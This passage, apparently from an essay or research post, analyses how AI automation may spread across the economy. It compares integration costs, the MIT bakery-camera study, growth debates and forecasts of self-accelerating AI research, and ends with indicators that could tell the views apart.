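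The big increase comes when integration gets cheaper too, which doesn't require Byrnes's design. If the AI systems that do the development also make integration 100 times cheaper, development costs $900,000 and integration $100,000, for a total of $1 million. Companies then automate all 10,000 tasks, although each still needs a project. In this model, the gap between the automated-development view and the single-design view depends mainly on integration costs.

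Some of those costs may not fall, no matter how capable the AI is. If approvals and decisions about access cost $2 million per task and everything else is free, companies automate 5,000 tasks.

The last column matters for anyone who forecasts economic output. The 9,000 tasks worth between $1 million and $10 million have about the same total value as the 90 tasks worth between $100 million and $1 billion, so automating 10,000 tasks instead of 1,000 raises the value of the automated work by only a third. A forecaster who counts affected occupations would therefore see a large difference between the three views, while one who adds up the value of the work would see a much smaller one.

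These results depend on the assumed distribution of task values. If there were fewer small tasks for every large one, cheaper integration would add fewer tasks. The model also assumes each task has one buyer, but thousands of firms may do the same task and could share the cost of development.

### Why a bakery wouldn't buy the camera

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), mostly at MIT, estimated such costs for real jobs in *Beyond AI Exposure*, which looked at tasks that a computer could do by analysing images. In one example, five bakers at a small bakery each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone bad. A camera with a trained model could do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year.

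Based on a single real project, the study estimates that engineering such a system costs $1,765,000 for the first six months and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Over five years, at the study's 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $2.9 million in present value and save the bakery about $65,000. A supplier would need around 44 bakeries to cover the engineering, even if connecting each bakery cost nothing.

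Svanberg and colleagues repeated this comparison for 414 visual tasks across American businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of reaching that accuracy. Automation would save a firm money on work that accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks. Cutting the engineering cost to a fifth would have raised that share to at most 33%. They found that the share rises steadily only if costs fall exponentially, as in the invented model, where each tenfold fall in cost adds a quarter of the total value.

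The figures are out of date, because the study assumed that firms would train a type of image-recognition network from 2014. A general model in 2026 may be able to judge a photograph of flour without extra training. But the researchers also calculated a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and a firm pays only a small engineering team, $165,000 to set up the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. Even then, the share rose only to 49%. For the other half of the wages, the firm had too little of the work to justify even a small team. This is good evidence that cheap development isn't enough, at least while each firm needs its own engineers. The study doesn't separate development from integration, though, so we can't use it to estimate either one.

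*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, lets each firm choose how accurate its system should be. The earlier study assumed that a firm automates a task either fully or not at all. Near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than good accuracy, so it is often cheaper to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. When each firm built its own system, the researchers found it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. That figure rose sharply when all firms doing the same task used one system. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because the two studies model the choice differently.

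Forecasts that count a task as either automated or not can miss partial automation. Suppose fully automating burst-pipe claims is worth $60 million to an insurer but costs $100 million, while a system for the simplest 80% of the work is worth $48 million and costs $30 million. The insurer would reject the full system but gain $18 million from the partial one. It would still employ adjusters for the difficult claims, possibly for a long time.

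### The tasks that are left over

In *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder of Mechanize, discussed whether economic growth would become explosive if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a probability of 65%, and Clancy 10 to 20%. One of the main points they debated was how much the remaining human work matters for growth.

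Clancy used a model in which developing a new technology requires completing every task on a long list. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the people who used to do them can help with the other half, so the work gets done in half the time. By the same reasoning, automating 90% of tasks makes progress ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. If companies automate only 1% of tasks each year while invention gets 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at about 2%. Clancy thinks this happened in the twentieth century.

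Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small pieces of production and required many expensive changes around them, whereas an AI that can do everything a person can might take over many tasks "in one go", with fewer changes to existing procedures. Besiroglu also thinks people underestimate how far a very large number of digital workers could make up for missing human ones, even if AI still couldn't do a quarter of tasks.

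If Clancy's model is right, the last few percent of tasks matter a great deal for research and invention. A forecaster who holds the single-design view can expect those tasks to disappear, but one who thinks that approvals or tests on real customers will always take time should expect slower growth, even with very capable AI.

### What published forecasts take for granted

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts that AI systems will first become better than the best human programmers at AI companies and speed up AI research. They will then learn to do all of that research, which will soon lead to AI that is better than people at every kind of mental work. The group has changed its dates several times but kept this order. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes one of the group's later milestones as an AI that at least matches top human experts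 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

This forecast is close to the automated-development view. It assumes that automated researchers can find or create what they need to learn jobs such as claims handling, or that better general methods make this unnecessary. The success of AI agents at post-training small models somewhat supports the early steps, but it supports the later steps much less because those agents had public tests to work with.

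Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also puts AI software research first, then computer chip design, then chip production. AI laboratories can generate their own data and have direct access to their own work, and a new training run takes only about three months. Chip designers often pass specialised knowledge from master to apprentice outside the AI laboratories, and they have to test their ideas in the physical world. Building new chip factories takes years. Supporters of the applications view emphasise the same obstacles, but Forethought expects AI to get past them quickly, one field at a time.

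In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett oppose the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research and development. As an example of that view, they cite *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which three of the five benefits he expects from AI involve research. They argue that research has historically accounted for only about a fifth of labour productivity growth. They add that researchers also have to plan, interpret images and keep track of long projects, so an AI that could replace them completely could do most other jobs too. Using it in all those jobs would be worth far more than using it only for research.

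Erdil and Besiroglu's argument suggests that AI will become able to do many jobs at about the same time, as the single-design view predicts, but not that this will happen soon. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked them why it should take another 30 years to automate remote work completely. That was Erdil's estimate for automating literally everything that people can do remotely, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier.

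The word "completely" is the weak point, because AI could speed up research a great deal while people still do part of it. AI could also take over research first because an AI company can integrate it most easily. The first AI able to do both research and claims handling might therefore spend its first year doing only research.

Forecasts of spectacular inventions face a further difficulty, according to Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter. Some technologies are much harder to develop than others, and hardly anyone has estimated how long each would take. Ajeya Cotra, for example, thinks that a year or two after AI systems take over invention, they will probably develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI accepts that automated AI research could plausibly produce systems far better than today's experts. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying the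 number and speed of the AI workers available, and working out the steps. It knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with plenty of robots could double its supply within weeks. Forecasters would have to do this work separately for each technology, even if AI does all the development.

### Can AI research speed up on its own?

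Forecasts that start with AI research need it to feed on itself, so that better AI improves the methods that produce the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong this loop has to be to keep speeding up without more people or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. By their estimates, the condition is roughly:

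1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1

The 1 means that the efficiency of training methods has roughly doubled each time research effort doubled. The 6.5 measures how strongly better efficiency raises a model's score, with each doubling of efficiency adding about 4.5 points. *r* is how much research effort grows with each extra point. To keep up the pace, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so effort must grow by about 15% per point.

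The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when coding agents were just beginning. In a survey by Anthropic, its engineers said that a recent model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

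Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only part of research, which also needs computing power for experiments. But the average hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the calculation gives a reason to doubt that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but not to doubt that it will begin soon.

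The paper also separates *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to speed up. Suppose each 1% gain in the efficiency of training methods makes further gains come 0.2% faster, but also reduces the benefit for other jobs by 0.3%, because those jobs lack data. AI research then accelerates, while progress in the other jobs slows. The insurer would hear about remarkable progress in mathematics and programming but get little help with burst pipes.

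The two kinds of capability could converge again. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to improve benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and update its own weights after deployment. Automated development would then have produced something much like Byrnes's design. Forecasts based on the automated-development view could be right for a few years, and forecasts based on the single-design view after that.

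Integration could also affect AI research. Laboratories need money for chips, and much of it will have to come from customers or from investors who expect customers. If insurers and hospitals take years to integrate AI, laboratories may have less to spend on the next model. The applications view can therefore matter even to someone forecasting only AI research.

### What to watch for

The views predict different things about how the next few generations of models will spread.

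| What to measure | Applications view | Automated-development view | Single-design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours of development per new use | Stay high in difficult fields | Fall close to zero | Fall close to zero |
| Data and computing spent on preparing a system for a new job | Limited by what people can organise | High, and separate for each job | Little beyond reading, asking and practising |
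| Skill at a job that nobody has trained models for | Stays low until people start a project | Rises after AI runs a project | Rises within weeks of starting the job |
| Work after three months in the same job | Improves when engineers update the system | Improves when AI updates it | Improves through the system's own experience |
| Order in which jobs benefit | By money and available staff | By how easily AI can get data and scores | Nearly all together, apart from integration |

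A company could test the automated-development view against the single-design view by giving the same general model to two similar claims departments. In one, AI engineers would spend a month labelling files and training the model before it started work. In the other, it would start at once, with the claims manual and a colleague to ask. If the second copy did equally well after three months without being retrained, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's single-design view. The test should use a job for which laboratories haven't bought training environments, and they may soon buy some for claims handling.

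Integration time needs to be measured separately because it has such a large effect in the model with 10,000 tasks. Companies could record how long it takes between an AI model first passing their tests and doing the job for real customers. If AI models keep improving but this still takes 18 months, better learning won't speed up automation much. If it falls to a few weeks, even at small firms with old software, forecasts that many tasks will suddenly be automated at about the same time become much more believable.

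Laboratories could help by publishing how much of their research budget they spend running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the most useful missing figures. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a newer model than others would help more, because it would measure how much each extra point of ability adds to research.

The forecast that coding leads to AI research and then to everything else can also be tested simply and early. Mertens and colleagues found that success at written work tasks was rising by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If AI research speeds up sharply but this rate of improvement stays the same over the next two years, and models still fail at many of the tasks, the acceleration would look narrow and insurers would have little reason to change their plans. A clear increase in the rate soon after the research sped up would support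 the forecast, especially if it occurred in jobs for which laboratories hadn't bought more practice material.
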